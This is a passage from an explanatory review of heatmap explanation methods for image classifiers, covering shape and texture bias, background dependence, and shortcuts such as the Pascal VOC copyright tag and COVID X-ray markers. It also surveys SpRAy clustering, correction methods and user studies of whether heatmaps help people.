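where $r_i$ is the position of the correct class in the network's ranking for image $i$. A first place counts as 1, a second place as 0.5 and a hundredth place as 0.01. The preference for texture is the texture sensitivity divided by the sum of both sensitivities. For a standard ResNet-50 it was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

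This doesn't refute the earlier result, because the two tests measure different things. The new one measures whether a network can recognise an hourglass from its shape and brain coral from its texture, but it never combines the shape of one class with the texture of another. A network could therefore do equally well on both halves of the test and still classify the cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. The balance between the two scores also depends on which classes the researchers chose, and they chose ones that are easy to recognise.

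In both newer studies, some recent networks use shape more. CLIP, which learns from images with captions, came closest to people in the suppression test. In the 2026 benchmark, versions of CLIP and of DINOv2, a family of networks trained without labels, were significantly biased toward shape. More accurate networks generally recognised both cues better. It was reasonable to describe the standard convolutional networks of 2018 as biased toward texture, at least when the cues conflict, but that description is out of date for image classifiers in general.

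### Heatmaps while the background changes

Few studies alter the context and compute heatmaps on the same images. In *Lost in Context*, Adhikari, Kumar and colleagues (2024) did so with five methods, including Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and ScoreCAM, which weights each feature map by how well the part of the image it highlights supports the class. They didn't include LRP or plain sensitivity analysis. For each heatmap, they measured the share of the scores outside the object's outline.

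They used the swapped backgrounds from Xiao and colleagues. These are the accuracies, in percent, for the nine broad classes:

| Network | Original | Black background | Same-class background | Random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 95.9 | 88.1 | 89.6 | 83.8 |
| ResNet-50, nine classes only | 95.8 | 84.5 | 90.7 | 76.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 96.9 | 91.0 | 91.4 | 86.1 |
| EfficientNet | 95.4 | 84.4 | 86.2 | 76.8 |
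| Vision transformer | 96.5 | 84.9 | 89.3 | 83.7 |

Fog, snow, blur and other disturbances of the background lowered the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50 by 2.5 points on average, compared with 10 points for replacing the background.

ScoreCAM's heatmaps showed which of two networks depended more on the background, which Grad-CAM had failed to do in the noise experiment. The ResNet-50 trained only on the nine classes loses 14.5 points when a random background replaces one from the same class, while the standard ResNet-50 loses 5.8. ScoreCAM placed more than 60% of the first network's scores on the context, but less than 40% of the second's. Adhikari and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the training set, but this is doubtful because Xiao and colleagues found that more images hardly reduced the dependence on the background.

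The heatmaps were much less informative within a single network. For images that the standard ResNet-50 classified correctly, the context's share of the heatmap scores stayed about the same whether the background was the original, one from the same class or one from another class. Even when the background was black, the context received over 30% of the scores. Backgrounds of noise or average colour gave similar results.

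Adhikari and colleagues treat this as an error in the heatmap methods because a black background contains no information about the object. They are probably partly right, since the coarse cells of Grad-CAM and related maps spill over an object's outline.

A background without information can still affect the network. Blacking out the background lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 95.9% to 88.1%, so a faithful heatmap might have to give the black pixels nonzero scores. The basic LRP rule would give them zero wherever black is coded as zero, whether or not the network ignored them.

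### Why relevance on the object doesn't protect the prediction

A classifier can put most of its relevance on an object and still fail when the background changes. Part of the reason is that a heatmap explains one class score, while the prediction depends on a comparison between classes. Suppose the scores for "boat" and "truck" are simple sums of what the object and its background contribute:

| Picture | "Boat" score | "Truck" score | Prediction |
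|---|---|---|---|
| Boat on water | 6 from boat + 2 from water = 8 | 3 from boat + 0 from water = 3 | Boat |
| Boat on a road | 6 from boat + 0 from road = 6 | 3 from boat + 4 from road = 7 | Truck |

The share of "boat" relevance that lies on the boat rises from 75% on the water to 100% on the road. The "boat" heatmap therefore looks even better on the road, although the prediction there is wrong. The cause of the error appears only in the heatmap for "truck" or in a heatmap of the difference between the "truck" and "boat" scores.

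The measurements by Adhikari and colleagues are consistent with this. They computed each heatmap for the class the network predicted, whether or not it was correct. On the swapped backgrounds, the context's share of the heatmap was about 20% higher for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones. This difference could help someone investigate a known error, but it gives no warning while the boat is in use.

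The contradiction is also smaller than it may seem. If changing the background lowers a network's accuracy by 6 points, most of its predictions still hold, so most of its evidence may well lie on the object. An average share of 70% or 80% on the object can't be used to identify the images that the network will get wrong when the background changes.

### Regions that help and then hurt

In the boat example, each part contributes a fixed amount whatever surrounds it. In real networks, the contribution of the same patch can even change sign. Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, study regions that raise the class score when little else is visible but lower it when most of the image is there. If $v(T)$ is the class score when only the patches in $T$ are visible, region $D$ contributes

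$$\Delta_D(T) = v(T \cup D) - v(T)$$

In one picture of a stove, the visible part of the scene gave a "stove" score of 9.00. Revealing the fire as well lowered the score to 7.80, although fire raised it when there was little other evidence. Revealing an American flag likewise lowered a "flagpole" score from 9.87 to 7.05.

A single number cannot fully describe such a region. Shapley values average its contribution over surroundings of every size. Suppose the fire changed the stove score by 3 with nothing else visible, by 3 with half the picture visible, and by −1 with the whole picture visible. If these were the only cases, its Shapley value would be about 1.67. The heatmap would mark the fire as evidence for a stove even though it lowers the stove score for the complete picture.

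Nagarajan and colleagues propose the least core, a way of dividing a total that comes from game theory. The patch scores must add up to the score of the whole image, $v(N)$, and every group of patches must receive at least the score it would produce alone, minus an allowance $\varepsilon$ that is as small as possible. If $C$ is everything except $D$, it follows that

$$x(D) = v(N) - x(C) \le v(N) - v(C) + \varepsilon$$

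where $x$ is the total given to a region. A region that lowers the score of the complete image can therefore receive at most $\varepsilon$ minus the damage it does. In the stove picture, the fire received 3.60 from Shapley values and 0.85 from the least core. Over 354 such regions with ResNet-50, the averages were 2.34 and 1.26, while on randomly placed regions the least core gave slightly more than Shapley values did.

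The researchers chose these regions because their contributions changed sign, so the results can't show how common the problem is. The least core still gave the fire a positive score, which could mislead a reader in the same way, though less strongly. The calculation also fills hidden patches with the average colour, so some of the sign changes may come from the unusual images this creates, as with the patch over the spider.

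Even so, the study gives a second reason why heatmaps don't predict what happens on a new background. A heatmap scores an object's pixels on the current background, and the same pixels may contribute more, less or negatively on a different one.

### Two cues in the same pixels

A heatmap can't separate cues that lie in the same place, as with the flicker's head. A network that classifies the cat with an elephant's skin as a cat and one that classifies it as an elephant could both have heatmaps that cover the animal and are brightest along its edge, which is both its contour and where the skin pattern stops or changes direction.

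Even a complete outline in an LRP map could come from a network that responds only to short pieces of edge, as in the example of the white sail. If the network still recognises the animal after the picture is cut into nine pieces and rearranged, it didn't need the complete shape. If the prediction fails, the arrangement probably mattered, unless the new edges between the pieces caused the failure.

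The two ResNet-50s trained by Geirhos and colleagues would be a good test of whether heatmaps can show how much a model uses shape. They have the same architecture, but when shape and texture conflict, one follows shape 22% of the time and the other 81%. If their LRP maps traced outlines equally well, a traced outline would be weak evidence that a model uses shape.

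## Shortcuts found with heatmaps, and what people learn from them

A heatmap can draw attention to evidence far from the object. Researchers used heatmaps to find one of the best-known shortcuts in image classification, a copyright tag in the corner of horse pictures. It is much less clear how many shortcuts heatmaps miss, and whether they help people who don't already know what to look for.

### The copyright tag in the horse pictures

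Lapuschkin and colleagues came across a small copyright tag while comparing CaffeNet with the Fisher vector classifier on Pascal VOC 2007. For horses, CaffeNet's LRP maps marked the animal, but the Fisher vector maps put almost all their relevance in the bottom left corner, where the researchers found the tag when they looked more closely.

The test results had not revealed this. The two classifiers had nearly the same average precision for horses, 80.5% for Fisher vectors and 81.6% for CaffeNet. About a fifth of the horse pictures in both the training and test sets had the tag, so a classifier that relied on it did well on both. Researchers had used the collection as a benchmark for years, apparently without anyone noticing.

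In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) checked the suspicion by editing pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier labelled it "horse". Removing the tag barely changed CaffeNet's prediction or heatmap. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

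They also compared tagged and untagged test images. The Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the horses in the tagged images, while the tag made little difference to CaffeNet. The tagged images came from a single online collection and might have been easier for other reasons, but if so, CaffeNet should have done better on them too.

The way the Fisher vector classifier represents a picture partly explains this. It computes separate measurements for eight areas: the whole image, three strips and four quarters. A tag that always sits near the same corner therefore affects the measurements for the same areas each time, and the linear classifier can give those measurements a large weight. CaffeNet had already learned from ImageNet, which includes zebras and a class for brown horses, before training on Pascal pictures.

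CaffeNet was also trained on the 2012 version of the collection, not the 2007 version, so the comparison doesn't show that deep networks ignore such tags in general. Later experiments with planted watermarks show that deep networks often use them.

The 2019 paper also includes a small test of the earlier prediction about boats out of the water. The Fisher vector classifier labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane", while CaffeNet's heatmap for "boat" still showed positive evidence along the wreck's outline.

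### Grouping heatmaps across a collection

Someone had to look at the right heatmaps to notice the tag, and nobody can carefully inspect the heatmaps for a whole image collection. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore proposed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps so that a person only needs to examine a few from each group.

They compute an LRP map for every image of a class and shrink each map to 20 by 20 values. They then link two maps if either is among the other's $k$ most similar maps, where $k$ is the logarithm of the number of maps. If $w_{ij}$ is 1 for linked maps and 0 otherwise, the links form a matrix $W$, from which they compute

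$$L = D - W$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix that holds each map's number of links. The eigenvalues of $L$ show how the maps divide into groups. An eigenvalue is a number $\lambda$ for which some nonzero vector $v$ satisfies $Lv = \lambda v$, and the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them.

For example, suppose the first of four maps is linked to the second, and the third to the fourth. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. A weak link of 0.1 between the second and third maps changes the eigenvalues to about 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1. The jump from 0.1 to 2 still indicates two groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues look for such a jump in the eigenvalues of a normalised version of $L$. A standard clustering algorithm then assigns each map to a group.

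This produced four groups for the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps. One marked the horse and rider, and another marked hurdles and other parts of a show-jumping course. The other two marked the copyright tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. CaffeNet's horse maps formed a single group.

The method also found a shortcut in CaffeNet that the researchers had missed when they looked through its heatmaps for all 20 classes. CaffeNet accepts only square images, so they had filled the space above and below wide pictures by repeating the border pixels. For aeroplanes, this usually produced plain blue strips, and one group of heatmaps marked those strips. Changing how they filled the space strongly affected the network's output. The shortcut had not been apparent from CaffeNet's outside-inside ratio for aeroplanes, which was very low.

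SpRAy groups heatmaps by where the relevance lies, not by what is there. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, point out that a watermark whose position varies would probably be split across several groups, as the tag was. Their alternative uses a segmentation model to find named parts of each picture, such as "eyes", "mane" or "watermark", and averages the heatmap scores within each part. It then compares these averages across many pictures.

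They tested this by training networks to tell horses from zebras, with a watermark in a random corner of some of the zebra pictures. When at least 15% of the zebra training pictures had the watermark, it ranked clearly among the most influential parts in LRP maps. Accuracy changed little until more than 25% of them had it. At the extreme, a network used only the watermark and classified every picture without one as a horse.

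The heatmaps therefore gave an earlier warning than accuracy did. But Hinns and Martens had already put "watermark" on the list of parts, and they computed the maps on test pictures that all had a watermark. This shows that heatmaps can confirm a suspected shortcut, which is easier than finding one that nobody suspected.

### Chest X-rays

Several medical classifiers have turned out to use image features unrelated to the disease. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) describes a well-known case, in networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In the training data, the X-rays of patients with and without the disease came from different sources, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the diagnosis.

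The networks were very accurate on new X-rays from the same sources but much less so on X-rays from other hospitals. Heatmaps often highlighted areas outside the lungs, including the letters radiographers place on an X-ray to mark left and right.

Besides making heatmaps, DeGrave and colleagues trained an image generator to turn X-rays without the disease into ones the network would classify as positive, and vice versa, then examined what the generator changed. They also swapped the letter markers between positive and negative X-rays, which shifted the network's output. Like adding the copyright tag to a sports car, the swap gave evidence that the network uses the marker, which a bright spot on a heatmap doesn't establish on its own.

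They also warn that testing at another hospital isn't enough. If the new hospital's pictures contain the same shortcut, the network can do well there without detecting the disease.

In both cases, a heatmap led researchers to a shortcut, which they confirmed by changing the picture. This is good evidence that heatmaps can be useful, but it doesn't show how often they are, because overlooked shortcuts rarely get reported. The blue strips are one of the few known examples, and the researchers who overlooked them had helped to invent LRP.

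### When nobody knows what to look for

To count how often heatmaps miss a shortcut, experimenters have to plant the shortcuts themselves. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and linked one class to a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They wanted to know whether an engineer who was unaware of the tag would notice a problem from the heatmaps before a hospital started using the model.

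They first checked that each network used its shortcut. They added the planted feature to images that the network had not assigned to the linked class, and counted how many switched to that class. A network counted as using the shortcut if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every planted feature and class.

They then computed sensitivity maps, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, and compared the maps using structural similarity:

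- If the shortcut is known, the map of a tagged image from a network that uses the tag should mark only the tag.
- If the shortcut is unknown, the user may have only untagged images. The maps of the two kinds of network should then differ, or the user gets no warning.
- A normal network's map of a tagged image shouldn't look like the map of a network that uses the tag, or the user gets a false alarm.

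The heatmaps could reveal a shortcut that was visible and known. They worked less well for the blurred background, and no method reliably revealed an unknown shortcut. The heatmaps also marked shortcuts that the network didn't use.

The second result is weaker evidence about faithfulness than it may seem. If an X-ray has no tag, a faithful heatmap may have nothing unusual to mark, even if the network would rely on a tag that was present. A heatmap explains only one picture, so a user without a picture that contains the shortcut won't see it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise computing the map for an image that contains the suspected feature and for the class linked to that feature, but users can do this only if they already suspect the feature.

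False alarms are a more serious fault. Some of these methods mark sharp edges whatever the network has learned, so a bright tag doesn't prove that the network uses it. Adebayo and colleagues didn't test whether LRP does this.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the extent of the negative result, arguing that explanations often contain information about unknown shortcuts, but in a form that people can't easily see. If so, a program that compares many heatmaps might find shortcuts that a person misses, which is the idea behind SpRAy.

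### How well grouping works on harder shortcuts

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy under much less favourable conditions than the horse pictures. They used five collections, each with two classes and one shortcut:

- Squares are artificial images in which the brightness of a small square determines the class and the brightness of the background is the shortcut.
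- In portraits of smiling and unsmiling celebrities, every picture has a watermark, and the shortcut is how opaque it is.
- In portraits of blond and non-blond celebrities, the shortcut is the person's gender.
- Camelyon17 contains microscope images of tissue with or without breast cancer, and the shortcut is a colour cast that differs between two hospitals.
- Follicle images show two stages of maturity in the ovary, and the shortcut is the follicle's size, which was already correlated with the stage.

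They made two versions of each collection except the follicles, for a total of nine. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matched the label in 98% of images. In the asymmetric version, only one class was linked this strongly to the shortcut. Each version had 1,000 images for training and validation, so a combination of class and shortcut that went against the pattern had only ten examples.

Validation accuracy again did not reveal the problem. With the symmetric cancer images, the network was 99.0% accurate on validation images that shared the shortcut, but 55.3% accurate on test images in which the shortcut no longer predicted the class.

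SpRAy was supposed to recover which images had which version of the shortcut. It worked almost perfectly on the squares, but Delzer and Bender couldn't get usable labels for four of the nine versions, including both with blond celebrities. For the symmetric watermark images, SpRAy assigned 30 unsmiling portraits to the group with an opaque watermark, but only six belonged there.

SpRAy sometimes found patterns that Delzer and Bender hadn't planted. A few of the cancer images had a black bar across them, and these formed a group that stood out more than the colour cast. The blond and non-blond portraits tended to group by background colour. These patterns may have been genuine shortcuts, but Delzer and Bender had no labels to check this.

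Even the successes depended heavily on the researchers. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so they tried many settings and then drew the groups by hand on two-dimensional plots. They already knew what the shortcut was, and doubt that someone who didn't would have reached the same groups. They also found that clear, readable heatmaps didn't necessarily group well, while some unattractive ones grouped very well. The maps needed to be consistent within each group and different from those in other groups.

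The copyright tag was easier to find because it was either present or absent, stayed near one corner and appeared in a fifth of the horse pictures. The 2019 result therefore doesn't show that SpRAy would find a rare or gradual shortcut. The 2026 failures come from very small collections and may overstate how hard it is to find shortcuts in larger ones.

### Correcting the classifier

Once someone has found a shortcut, the next step is to make the network stop using it. Delzer and Bender compared five ways of doing so. One of them, RR-ClArC, takes a hidden layer and finds the direction $v$ in which its activations differ between images with and without the shortcut. It then continues training with an added penalty:

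$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} + \lambda\,(\nabla_a S \cdot v)^2$$

Here $\nabla_a S$ contains the derivatives of the class score with respect to the layer's activations $a$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Sensitivity analysis suits this purpose because the aim is to make the score respond less to a change in the shortcut.

Another method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), uses an image generator instead of heatmaps. The generator alters a picture until the network changes its answer. A judge then decides whether the true class has changed. If only the watermark has changed, for example, CFKD adds the altered picture to the training set with its original label.

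The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the four combinations of class and shortcut. A network that followed only the shortcut would score 50. RR-ClArC needs to know which images have the shortcut, and the table gives its results with the true labels and with those from SpRAy:

| Collection | Uncorrected | RR-ClArC, true labels | RR-ClArC, SpRAy labels | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 79.6 | 86.8 | 94.5 |
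| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 92.4 | 90.4 | 91.5 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 68.7 | 57.0 | 79.6 |
| Cancer, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.1 | 75.8 | 75.4 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 79.8 | 68.8 | 83.9 |

When the methods that need true labels were given them, CFKD came first on six of the nine versions. This result deserves somewhat less weight because Bender helped to develop CFKD. The judge, a network trained on balanced data and standing in for a human expert, also gave CFKD information that the other methods lacked. The two methods that don't use explanation techniques were at a further disadvantage. One of them, which retrains only the last layer, usually had just 32 images to work with.

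Small differences in the table mean little. On the symmetric squares, RR-ClArC scored 7.2 points higher with the SpRAy labels than with the true ones, even though the two sets of labels were almost identical. The researchers had only two validation images for each rare combination, so choosing the best settings was partly luck. The larger drop on the smiling portraits is more informative. The candidates included a better RR-ClArC network, but the mislabelled validation images led the researchers to choose a worse one.

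### What people learn from heatmaps

Adebayo and colleagues also tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Only some learned beforehand that the classifier might rely on a shortcut. The participants saw the predictions alone, SmoothGrad maps, or one of two other kinds of explanation.

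When people weren't given the warning, no explanation helped them detect that a classifier relied on a shortcut. Even with it, only one method helped, and only for visible shortcuts. This method measures how strongly a network responds to a concept the user has named, such as stripes. SmoothGrad didn't help even with the warning, although the researchers' own measurements suggested that heatmaps can reveal a known, visible shortcut. The information in a heatmap evidently doesn't help people if they don't recognise it or don't know how much weight to give it.

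*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), is the user study most directly relevant to LRP. Its 64 participants saw example pictures with a network's answers, then predicted whether the network would recognise an object in a new picture. Those who also saw LRP maps of the examples were right about 61% of the time, compared with 55% for those who didn't. The maps helped people name particular features the network responded to, but this helped them little in predicting its answers. That is compatible with LRP's good removal scores, because a map can correctly show what the network used in one picture without helping people predict its answer for another.

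*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested 320 lay people and 11 experts on a more practical task, deciding whether a network's label for a picture was correct. Heatmaps helped no more than showing similar pictures from the training set. On closely related dog breeds, people who used heatmaps did worse than the network alone. This is unsurprising, since several methods give nearly the same map for both breeds.

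The largest of these studies, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), by Colin, Fel and colleagues, had 1,150 participants, who studied a network's decisions, with or without heatmaps, and then predicted its answers on new pictures. The methods included sensitivity analysis, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, but not LRP. In one task, the network used the background to tell huskies from wolves, and heatmaps helped people work this out. Heatmaps also helped in a leaf-classification task, where the network used details most people wouldn't know to look for. In a third task, with ImageNet pictures, no method was useful.

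The husky result is more encouraging than that of Adebayo and colleagues, probably because the tasks differed. Participants who see many examples with snow in the background can learn that the network responds to snow. Someone who has to approve a classifier, and may never see a picture containing the shortcut, has much less evidence to work with.

Nguyen's and Colin's teams also compared their results with automatic heatmap scores, and both found that the scores poorly predicted how much a method helped people. Colin's team suggests that better heatmaps may not be enough, and that people need a different kind of information.
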